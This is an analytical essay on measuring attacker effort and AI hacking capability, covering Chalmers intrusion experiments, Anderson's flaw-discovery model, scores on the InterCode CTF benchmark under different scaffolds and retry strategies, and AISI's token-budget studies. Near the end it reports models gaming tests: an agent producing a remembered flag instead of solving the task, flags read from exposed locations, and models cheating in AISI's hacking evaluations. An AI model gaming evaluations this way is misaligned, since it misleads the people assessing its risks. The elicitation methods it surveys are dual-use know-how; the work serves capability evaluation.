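How to add up the effort of several attackers is an open question. If they are alike, act independently and succeed at random, only their total effort matters, so 1,000 people attacking for an hour each are as dangerous as one person attacking for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether this is a reasonable way to count effort. It may not be, because a thousand beginners could all try the same few obvious things, and some systems may fall only to an attack above a certain size. The answer affects any comparison between thousands of hobbyists who modify an open-weight model and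 one state hacking unit with the same total budget.

### Students against a university network

Littlewood and colleagues proposed to answer some of these questions by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes the first attempt as a pilot to find out whether researchers could collect data this way.

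*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) gives a full account of the pilot, which ran from 4 February to 26 March 1993 at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and one file server, which other people kept using as normal. The attackers were final-year master's students in computer engineering, chosen for their particular interest in computers. They had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. Twenty-two students came to the briefing, and 13 later reported at least one attack or breach.

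The students described their education and experience before they started. For each attack they were to report their aims, the hours they worked, the computer time they used and any outside help. Software on the network logged more than 73,000 of their commands. Over seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that relied on known weaknesses or existing software:

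| Method | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a workstation in a mode that gives full control of it | 9 students | All succeeded, and 7 went on to take control of the server |
| Guess passwords with a publicly available program | 6 students | 4 succeeded, with 52 cracked passwords including repeats |
| Record the keystrokes of other users | 4 reported attacks | 1 succeeded and caught 28 passwords, one of them the system owner's |

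Effort proved hard to measure. One student ran a password-guessing program for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and cracked seven passwords. That took about 528 machine-hours but perhaps very little human work, and somebody else had spent time writing the program. Another student knew that the restart attack existed but had to search the manuals for the details, so spent far longer on it than most of the others. Some students left traps that would work only if another user triggered them. Several counted only their time at the keyboard and left out planning. Olovsson and colleagues could not see how to combine all this into a single number.

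An effort profile avoids the problem by keeping money, computing, time and skill separate, but two groups may then have no clear ranking. If one group has more computing power and the other has more skill, each can find things the other misses, and neither has made more effort overall.

The Chalmers researchers went on to a second experiment. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, describe the two together as studies of how to measure effort and reward. From data of this kind, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, formed a hypothesis that attacks go through three phases:

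- a learning phase, in which attackers rarely succeed, and owe any breach more to luck than to planning
- a standard attack phase, in which success is considerably more likely
- an innovative attack phase, in which success becomes less likely again.

In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) found that the times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. They concluded that traditional reliability methods could therefore apply to this phase. The doctoral thesis *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996) makes only the weaker claim that statistical tests make such a distribution "not improbable". Failing to rule out a distribution with such tests does not establish that it is the right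 one.

Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, call non-exponential rates the normal case in security, because attacks involve planning and strategy. The two positions are compatible if the constant rate lasts only while attackers work through methods they already know. A drop in the rate of breaches may then mean that the attackers have used up those methods, and the system may still have many weaknesses that someone with different methods or more patience could find.

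The pilot provides little evidence about the innovative phase, because most students stopped before reaching it. Many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the server, and very few tried further methods after one or two breaches. Almost half of the reports arrived in the first few days. By 5 March so little was happening that the experimenter announced an end date, hoping to revive interest. A plot of breaches against calendar time would have been misleading, because it would have flattened mainly as a result of the students stopping work. Plotting breaches against effort would have avoided this problem, but nobody had a reliable measure of effort.

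The students are reasonable stand-ins for insiders of moderate skill who have a legitimate account, use known tools and stop when they have what they want. Olovsson and colleagues thought stopping early was probably realistic for that system and those attackers. The students cannot stand in for people who want something valuable from a particular target. The students were not allowed to do damage, they risked no real punishment, and most said the prize had not affected what they did. The rules also forbade them to work together, although most of those who gave opinions afterwards would have preferred small groups and thought these more realistic.

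Olovsson and colleagues suggested testing better protected systems with more expert attackers. *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* describes a Chalmers study that instead used undergraduates with little security expertise and hardly any knowledge of the system. Their results reveal little about a state's hacking unit, which would begin its serious work roughly where the students gave up.

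### Making flaws harder to find

A later argument compared the difficulties of attackers and testers without measuring the attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the security engineer Ross Anderson considered a long-running dispute over whether publishing a program's source code makes it safer. Supporters said it helped users find and fix flaws, and opponents said it helped attackers find and exploit them. Anderson argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel.

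Suppose that flaw i has a small chance p(i) of showing itself in any hour of testing, and that testers repair each flaw as soon as they find it. After t hours, flaw i is still there with probability e^(−p(i)t). The expected rate of failures is therefore

E(t) = Σ p(i) · e^(−p(i)t)

If the flaws differ widely in how often they appear, this sum is close to K/t over a wide range of t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Bishop's bound N/(eT) also falls in inverse proportion to testing time. Anderson, Brady and Ball had argued that this is roughly the expected behaviour as well as the worst case, and it fits a pattern Adams had noticed in IBM's records.

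Now make every flaw λ times harder to find, perhaps by withholding the source code, so that each p(i) becomes p(i)/λ. If the testers have already finished t hours of work under the easier conditions, the flaws that they missed now show themselves λ times less often, and the failure rate drops to K/(λt). If the testers faced the harder conditions from the start, their t hours were worth only t/λ, so more flaws survived. The rate becomes

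Σ (p(i)/λ) · e^(−p(i)t/λ) = (1/λ) · E(t/λ) = (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t

The two factors of λ cancel, so the failure rate stays the same. The testers have removed fewer flaws, but the ones they left are harder for everyone to find.

The same formula covers cases in which only one side faces the difficulty. The table takes 10,000 hours of testing, λ = 5 and K = 1, so that 10,000 hours of testing produce a program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures on average:

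| Conditions for testers | Conditions for attackers | Failure rate | Average hours to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | K/t | 10,000 |
| Hard | Hard | K/t | 10,000 |
| Easy | Hard | K/(λt) | 50,000 |
| Hard | Easy | λK/t | 2,000 |

The last row could describe external testers who reach a model only through the customer interface, followed by people who download its weights and can change them.

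*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's later version of the argument, sets out the conditions under which it holds. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, and they must be independent and drawn from the same distribution. Testers must find them at random and repair them immediately. Anderson also cites Eric Rescorla's study of vulnerability databases, which found that discovery used up the supply of flaws very slowly, as expected from the K/t pattern. A developer who has released a model's weights cannot meet the repair condition, because other people already have copies.

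The flaws also have to vary in size, but the Goel–Okumoto curve assumes that they are all the same size. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and each shows itself once in 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours of testing, the expected failure rate is 0.0000045 an hour. If each flaw takes five times as long to show itself, for testers and attackers alike, the rate after the same amount of testing is 0.0027 an hour. That is about 600 times higher, so in this example an equal increase in difficulty for both sides greatly helps the attackers.

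### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson was mainly interested in how real systems depart from the ideal, and several of these departures concern the operational profile. Testers repeat the tests that interest them or suit their equipment instead of choosing tests at random. A program that seems very reliable after long testing by one person may therefore quickly show several bugs when a second person takes over. Anderson saw this as a reason to use many testers, who are more likely to resemble the eventual users.

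A long record without problems may also mean that nobody was looking. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the payments industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one helped people find the rest. That violates the assumption of independence and turns a very flat curve into a steep one.

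Motivation matters as well. Anderson observed that the evaluators a vendor hires often find flaws much less effectively than the outsiders who attack the product once it is on sale. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. The supply of skilled attackers changed almost overnight for a reason unrelated to the quality of the system.

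Attackers can also concentrate on one spot while defenders have to cover everything. Anderson compared attackers to Wild West bandits, who could gather their forces against any bank on the frontier. Volunteers, for example, are unlikely to examine an obscure Linux device driver as closely as a hostile government might. But he also argued that if flaws are scattered at random, no part of the code should reward an attacker more than any other, so concentrating brings no advantage.

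That reply holds only if the testers spread their work evenly. Suppose two components start with the same K, and testers spend 9,900 hours on one and 100 on the other. The K/t rule then gives failure rates of K/9,900 and K/100, so an attacker who works only on the less-tested component finds flaws 99 times as fast as one who works only on the other.

Anderson considered another imbalance more important, and it doesn't depend on a neglected component. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) imagines a large program with a million flaws, each of which causes a failure about once in a billion hours, so together they cause one about every 1,000 hours. An attacker with a day job, who can test for 1,000 hours a year, will therefore find a flaw in about a year. The defender has government resources and can test for 10 million hours a year, but has to find the same flaw before the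 attacker uses it.

Anderson says that after a year the defender will have found 100,000 flaws, with a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. His own inputs give 10,000 flaws and a 1% chance, which strengthens his point. Repairing 10,000 flaws out of a million raises the attacker's average time to find one from 1,000 hours to about 1,010. At the same pace, the defender would need almost 70 years to have an even chance of finding any particular flaw.

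This defender would keep finding a flaw every 1,000 hours for years, and such a steady rate is a clear sign that many flaws remain. A growth curve would therefore not mislead the defender as it misled the hypothetical evaluators.

Anderson suggested some ways to address this problem. If only 1% of the flaws affect security, the attacker needs 100 helpers or a market for swapping discoveries. One change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of flaws. Engineers could also make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check completely, although he doubted that software companies would accept the inconvenience.

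Evaluators who only want to know whether a model can do something dangerous have an easier task than Anderson's defender. They need to find only one way to elicit the ability, and it doesn't have to be the one an attacker would use. When a developer relies on blocking every way to elicit it, the evaluators' task becomes as hard as the defender's, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

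## One hacking benchmark, InterCode CTF, scored by successive teams

InterCode CTF is a set of 100 hacking tasks for beginners. Since 2023, successive teams have scored AI models on it, using different models and very different amounts of effort. Because the tasks hardly changed, the results give a rough measure of how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the people testing it. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are too old to show much about what AI can do now.

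Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, in *Language Agents as Hackers*, took InterCode CTF's tasks from picoCTF, an online competition for high-school students. Each is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a hacking exercise solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. Two team members built the set in six hours and needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. A third of the tasks test general computer skills, and most of the rest involve reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), cryptography or forensics.

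In 2023 the team gave GPT-4 a command line, one simple prompt and up to ten turns per task, where a turn is one command and its output. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, all within the first four turns. Yang and colleagues concluded that models had some basic knowledge of security but could not carry out multi-step hacking tasks "out-of-the-box".

Google's first tests gave a similar impression. *Gemini* (2023), the company's report on its first Gemini models, found that the strongest versions solved entry-level challenges with a command line, but every version struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration and planning. In March 2024 Google DeepMind published fuller tests of dangerous capabilities, in which Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode tasks. In September 2024 *EnIGMA* reported that its agent, which had interactive security tools designed for language models, solved 72 of 100 tasks.

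Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, compared their results with both scores in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Their agent, built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 81 of 85 tasks. They showed it its whole history instead of the last five commands, and more of each output. They installed common tools, including packages the model had tried to use but that were missing. The model wrote down its reasoning before each command, and a second model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through. The agent had 30 turns and five attempts at each task. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that the work took five weeks.

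Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, then studied how much an attacker could gain without human experts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), they gave a model a small computing budget and let it improve its own performance.

| Team | Model | Scaffold | Attempts | Rounds per attempt | Tasks excluded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Command line, simple prompt | 1 | 10 | 0 | 40 of 100 |
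| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | Command line | – | – | 19 | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | – | Interactive security tools | 1 | $3 limit per task | 0 | 72 of 100 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o, with plans from o1-preview | Standard tools, written reasoning, a plan | 5 | 30 | 15 | 81 of 85 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2025, baseline | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | Existing agent from New York University | 1 | 20 | 10 | 58% of 36 |
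| Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised prompts | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | Same, with revised prompts | 10 | 20 | 10 | 81% of 36 |

The DeepMind and EnIGMA scores here are those reported by Turtayev and colleagues, who do not list every setting. Their account of DeepMind's tasks is also inconsistent. They removed 15 tasks, mostly because the tasks depended on web resources that no longer existed, and say that DeepMind removed the same 15 and seven more. That would leave DeepMind with 78 tasks, not 81.

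Excluding tasks can change what a score means. Turtayev and colleagues wrote that their agents had saturated four categories, including binary exploitation (making a compiled program misbehave), but only one of the original four binary exploitation tasks remained after the exclusions.

### Newer models and greater effort

Between 2023 and the end of 2024 the best score rose from 40% to 95%. Part of the rise is arithmetic, since 40 solved tasks are 40% of 100 but 47% of 85. When Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4 on their 85 tasks with a setup close to the original, it again solved 40. They also ran newer models with that setup, and this makes it possible to separate the two causes:

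| Model | Setup | Attempts | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with plans from o1-preview | Improved | 5 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, with plans from o1-preview | Improved | 5 | 71 |

With the original setup and one attempt per task, o1-preview solved nine more tasks than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. GPT-4o, also newer than GPT-4, solved 14 fewer. The improved setup and extra attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 26 to 79, a gain of 53 tasks, almost six times the gain from replacing GPT-4 with o1-preview. Even GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, solved 22 more tasks with the improved setup than o1-preview solved with the original one.

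Petrov and Volkov later described this as GPT-4o rising from 40% to 92%, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. GPT-4o started at 31%, so their comparison understates the effect of effort.

Turtayev and colleagues also undid their changes one at a time. Most of these reversals reduced the number of tasks solved by two to four. Going back to the original way of reading the model's commands caused the largest drop, eight tasks, while cutting the limit from 30 turns to ten caused a drop of only four. The flat stretch in the 2023 results was therefore a fair guide to the effect of extra turns, but a very poor one to what the same kind of model could do with a better scaffold.

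The 95% probably somewhat overestimates performance on new tasks, because the team improved the agent on the same tasks used to score it. Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data, since the agent occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other tasks. When the team asked it to submit flags without doing the work, it got nine right, though seven of those took it only one or two turns and may have been easy. Memorised answers would help GPT-4o in both setups, so they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 26 and 79.

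According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI allowed the model ten attempts of up to 30 rounds each, twice Palisade's number of attempts. Going by attempts and rounds alone, a reader would guess that OpenAI had tried harder, but the model completed only 19% of high-school-level tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI's had no general-skills category, so the scaffold alone does not explain the gap.

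Petrov and Volkov cite a similar result on another benchmark. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, modified the agent and raised two scores that Meta had reported on its own hacking tests, one from 5% to 100% and the other from 24% to 76%.

### Eight GPU-hours

Palisade's staff improved their agent by reading its logs and fixing what went wrong. Wei and colleagues did not allow this kind of human help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and limited themselves to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, which cost less than $36. They discarded ten unusable tasks and divided the other 90 by difficulty into 54 for practice and 36 for the test.

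With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average. Within the budget, its success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to a little over 81%, or about eight more of the 36 tasks.

Wei and colleagues list five things that an adversary can vary:

- the number of attempts at each task
- the number of rounds in each attempt
- the instructions, which the model rewrites after a failure by reading the record of what it did
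- the model itself, by training it further on its own successful runs at the practice tasks
- the workflow in the scaffold, for which the model proposes new versions and the adversary keeps whichever does best in practice.

On an average attempt, the agent left 18.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved with 10 rounds, 16.2 with 20, and 15.1 with 30. Wei and colleagues found no further gain beyond 40 rounds. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent got stuck at the fifth round and repeated the same message until the rounds ran out.

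Two revisions of the workflow cut the number of unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, and seven more brought no further improvement. Wei and colleagues report that retraining the model on only 33 successful runs improved results on the test tasks, but they count 16.2 unsolved tasks before this training and 16.8 after it. Longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so the model gained less from repeated attempts.

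The first and third methods work only if the attacker can start again. An attacker can try to decode a file copied to their own computer as often as they like, but can't keep guessing passwords on a login page that locks the account after several wrong ones. Wei and colleagues call tasks like the first non-stateful, because the attacker can reset them, and tasks like the second stateful, because they keep a record of what the attacker has done. Retrying also depends on knowing when an attempt has worked, which is usually obvious in hacking.

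When attackers cannot retry a task, they have to make their improvements in advance, through retraining or a better workflow. Retraining, including practice runs and the final test, took 7.1 of the eight hours of computing. At a budget this small, most of the added risk therefore comes from tasks that attackers can retry, and Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two kinds of task separately. The 0.81 applies only to tasks that allow retries.

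### The curve over repeated attempts

When an agent repeats the same task k times with the same setup, the share of tasks that it solves at least once usually follows a simple law:

success after k attempts ≈ exp(a · k^(−b))

Here a is negative and b is positive. Wei and colleagues print b as negative, but success would then fall with more attempts. The success rate of a single attempt (k = 1) is e^a, and b sets how quickly success rises as k increases. Wei and colleagues' results on the 36 test tasks fit a = −0.54 and b = 0.40.

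The shape fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The agent solves most of the easy tasks in the first few attempts and the hard ones more slowly, much as software testing finds frequent faults sooner than rare ones. Unlike the Goel–Okumoto curve, the law has no ceiling below 100%. With these values, the agent would need about 360 attempts to reach 95%.

| Attempts | Same prompt each time | Fitted law | Revised prompt after each failure |
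|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 75.2% | 77.8% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 77.9% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |

The runs with revised prompts happened to score slightly lower on the first attempt, which involves no revision. They were ahead from the second attempt onwards.

The reason lies in how testers calculate the curve for repeated attempts. They do not need to run every number of attempts separately. Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times, counted the number of successes c, and calculated the chance that k runs drawn at random from the 12 would include at least one success:

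1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This works because every run starts from the same prompt, so no run affects another. A task with no successes in 12 runs scores zero however large k is.

Revising the prompt breaks that condition. After a failure, the model writes itself a short note on what to stop doing and what to try instead, which changes its chances on the next attempt. A task that was close to hopeless under the original prompt may become feasible. This effect can't be predicted from the 12 original runs, so Wei and colleagues had to measure it by running the revised attempts. Each revision needs only one extra request to the model.

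They rank prompt revision as the most dangerous of the five methods within the budget, but their figures support a weaker claim. After five attempts, revision left 8.0 tasks unsolved and repetition left 8.9. After ten, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0, a gap of less than a third of a task. Revised attempts also took more GPU time, so eight GPU-hours allowed up to 33 plain attempts but at most 15 revised ones. Plain repetition would reach 87% if the fitted law held for 33 attempts, though that extrapolates well beyond the 12 runs. Revision may therefore not have solved more tasks than repetition for the same GPU time.

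Even a small gap shows the problem with stopping when the curve flattens, because it came from the easiest possible change of method. Wei and colleagues tabulated what earlier evaluators had varied. Anthropic had used 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI 12 for o3 and o4-mini. The British and American AI safety institutes had used ten attempts and up to 100 rounds for OpenAI's o1. None of them had tested revised prompts, retraining or workflow changes. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has. This would be an improvement but would leave the other three methods untested.

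In another example, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber-Zero* that extra attempts helped their models less as the total approached five. They suggested that the first few attempts had already captured most of the useful lines of reasoning. That is plausible for a model that stays the same, but they had just retrained these models on simulated runs written from published solutions. Retraining had raised the smallest model's single-attempt score on 91 InterCode tasks from 42% to 65%, and the largest model's from 66% to 82%. A plateau in the original models' scores over repeated attempts would not have shown that retraining could produce these gains.

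### Why evaluators stopped where they did

Limited time and money explain some of the modest effort. Yang and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and planned to test more models and methods once they had more computing power and time. Turtayev and colleagues left o1-preview out of the repeated attempts because of the cost. They also barred text editors and other interactive programs to keep the agent simple and reliable.

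Other limits were deliberate. EnIGMA had allowed $3 per task, which gives a cheap model many more rounds than an expensive one. Zhuo and colleagues replaced this with a flat limit of 40 rounds to treat models with different prices equally. Wei and colleagues barred outside help because it would make it unclear whether the model or the helper had created the risk, which matters for legal liability. They also kept the budget small to show how little an attacker needs.

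These are good reasons for someone comparing models or assigning responsibility, but an attacker doesn't care about treating models equally and will take help from anyone. Wei and colleagues say that real adversaries could add web browsing, inspect failures by hand or use more sophisticated training, so their score of 0.81 is better read as a minimum.

### Paying outsiders to try

Palisade proposed open competitions as a way to get more varied effort without hiring more staff. Petrov and Volkov ran two hacking competitions in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box that anyone could enter with an AI agent.

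The first competition lasted 48 hours, with 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. The organisers had chosen the difficulty so that Palisade's own plain agent would solve about half, but it solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four came from the team CAI, which had spent about 500 hours developing it. Another came from an individual entrant who had spent 17 hours adapting existing agents. A third was Palisade's other entry, which was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with a prompt for CTF challenges. The competition was therefore too easy to show how much the extra development time had helped.

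The second competition began a week later and had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. Claude Code solved five of the challenges (8%), after solving 95% in the first event. An agent could complete every challenge in the first event on its own machine, but about two thirds of the new ones required it to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its setup for that. This is an operational profile mismatch in Musa's original sense, since the agent was the same and the mix of tasks had changed.

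CAI did best, solving 20 challenges and finishing 859th, ahead of about 90% of the human teams. This result probably understates its ability, because the team switched it off after three hours, with days of the competition left. *CAI* (2025), the team's own account, reports that the agent had 30 of the 77 flags at that point and stood 22nd.

Petrov and Volkov argue that such bounties are a fast and cheap way for developers to check their internal evaluations. This one was cheap, since even the entire prize pool would have paid CAI only $15 an hour for its 500 hours of work. But the organisers could not choose who took part. They invited nine startups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although CAI's team volunteered. People who enter a contest for a modest prize and a place on a leaderboard bring ideas that an in-house team may lack, but they have little reason to keep working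 for months, as a well-resourced attacker might.

### Current models on the same tasks

Beginner tasks are no longer much of a test for the strongest models. By November 2025, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, had entered GPT-5 in live competitions against elite teams, and it outperformed 90–95% of them. The organisers wrote all the challenges for those events, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Researchers still use InterCode to compare small models that run on local computers, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

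In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six of the strongest models available to them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on InterCode and three harder sets. They used an existing scaffold with its default settings and a limit of $3 per attempt. On InterCode, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of runs, below the 95% that Palisade had reported for 2024 models.

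This probably reflects differences in how the two teams tested rather than models becoming worse at beginner tasks. Palisade gave its agent five attempts and a scaffold developed on these same tasks, and it removed the tasks that depended on missing web resources. Milner and colleagues seem to have kept some of those. In one run, the agent could not download the file it needed because the server's address no longer worked. It wrote that the challenge was well known and produced the correct flag anyway.

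They also checked how the models had obtained each flag. The median model demonstrated a solution for only 64% of the flags it recovered on InterCode. Across the four sets, most flags without a demonstrated solution were exposed where the agent could read them, and far fewer came from recall or outside lookup. A score on these tasks can therefore understate what a model could do with more effort and overstate how much hacking it did.

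## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger computing budgets

On InterCode CTF, a better scaffold helped far more than longer attempts, and Wei and colleagues found no gain beyond 40 rounds with their small open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before their release, gave stronger models harder hacking tasks and got a different result. It kept the scaffold simple and raised the token budget, and scores kept rising well past the budgets evaluators normally use.

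### Ten to fifty times the usual budget

Evaluators used to have a good reason to keep token budgets small. Most models lost track of what they had tried and could not recover from mistakes, so extra tokens raised the cost of a test without raising the score. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggested that extra tokens had begun to raise the scores of the strongest models around November 2025.

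AISI worked with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, which lets a model keep working after its record of the attempt outgrows its memory, for example by replacing the older part with a summary. Newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

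Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If that model follows the logarithmic rule exactly, it gains 5.4 points per doubling:

success (%) = 5 + 5.4 · log₂(T/2)

where T is the budget in millions of tokens. Now suppose that evaluators test it at 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, stop there, and fit a curve of the Goel–Okumoto shape:

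| Budget (million tokens) | Success under the logarithmic rule | Evaluators' fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 16 | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 30.0% | 23.9% |

The fitted curve stays within 0.7 points of all four results and levels off at 24%. But the model reaches 30% at 50 million tokens, and another doubling would take it to 35%. Evaluators relying on the curve would wrongly conclude that a larger token budget would barely improve the model's results.

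The gain per extra million tokens would mislead them too. It falls from 2.7 points between 2 and 4 million tokens to 0.7 points between 8 and 16 million. On a logarithmic curve, this gain shrinks in inverse proportion to the tokens already used, as the failure rate did in Anderson's argument about software flaws. The logarithmic pattern must end at some budget, since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time, but results at small budgets do not show where.

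### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study at AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, to find out whether the pattern extended beyond hacking. They tested three successive models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's existing results on two hacking benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five. The study includes twelve models in all.

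Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold and compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five, it was told after every answer whether the answer was right, and in the other five, only that the answer had been saved. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

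| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest typical budget in published tests | Budget in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
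| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| AISI's hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated network) | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

McFadyen and colleagues describe their budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual ones. That is true of the mathematics, expert-knowledge and medical tests, but on the two software benchmarks the new budget was less than twice the largest published one, so a small gain there is unsurprising. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from a lower budget on the same benchmarks and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra tokens can therefore appear to matter a great deal for software or hardly at all, depending on the starting budget.

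The averages also hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models was almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath results are also fragile because they come from only twelve tasks.

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope at the end of the tested range:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

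AISI called growth weak if scores rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which meant the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. By this test, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. Results for mathematics, software engineering and expert knowledge varied by model. On HealthBench, all six models' scores had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

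Published scores rarely come with enough detail to place them on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks and found that 42 did not report a token budget and more than nine in ten did not report a turn limit.

### The HealthBench plateau

HealthBench is the best evidence that more computing does not always uncover more ability, but it is weaker than it looks because the models hardly used their larger budget. At least 99.5% of unsuccessful attempts ended when the model repeated itself, rather than when it ran out of tokens. The flat curve shows that one long attempt soon stopped producing new answers.

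McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget among ten shorter, independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of HealthBench tasks solved rose from 50% to 78%, the largest gain on any of the five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, and on the other three it rose by between 3 and 6 points. A team that tested only longer attempts would have reported no room for improvement on HealthBench, even with the same number of tokens.

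The 78% figure is based on the best of a model's ten answers, and a patient asking for medical advice has no way to tell which answer is best. The figure also depends on the threshold for success, which McFadyen and colleagues set at the median score.

The best way to use a computing budget also changed with newer models. The advantage of ten short attempts over one long one shrank on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models mostly gained by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while reductions in token use were uneven. An evaluator who settled on many short attempts because they suited early-2025 models would therefore underestimate later models by more than earlier ones.

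### Feedback and diminishing returns

Telling a model whether each answer is right can inflate its test score. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. McFadyen and colleagues found that the feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

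How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Hackers usually know when an attempt has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure may not know for weeks. AISI collected its hacking results only with feedback on correctness, so these data can't show how much of the rise on hacking tasks depends on that feedback. Some hacking scores may also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a model that cheats may get the flag without the skill the task was meant to test.

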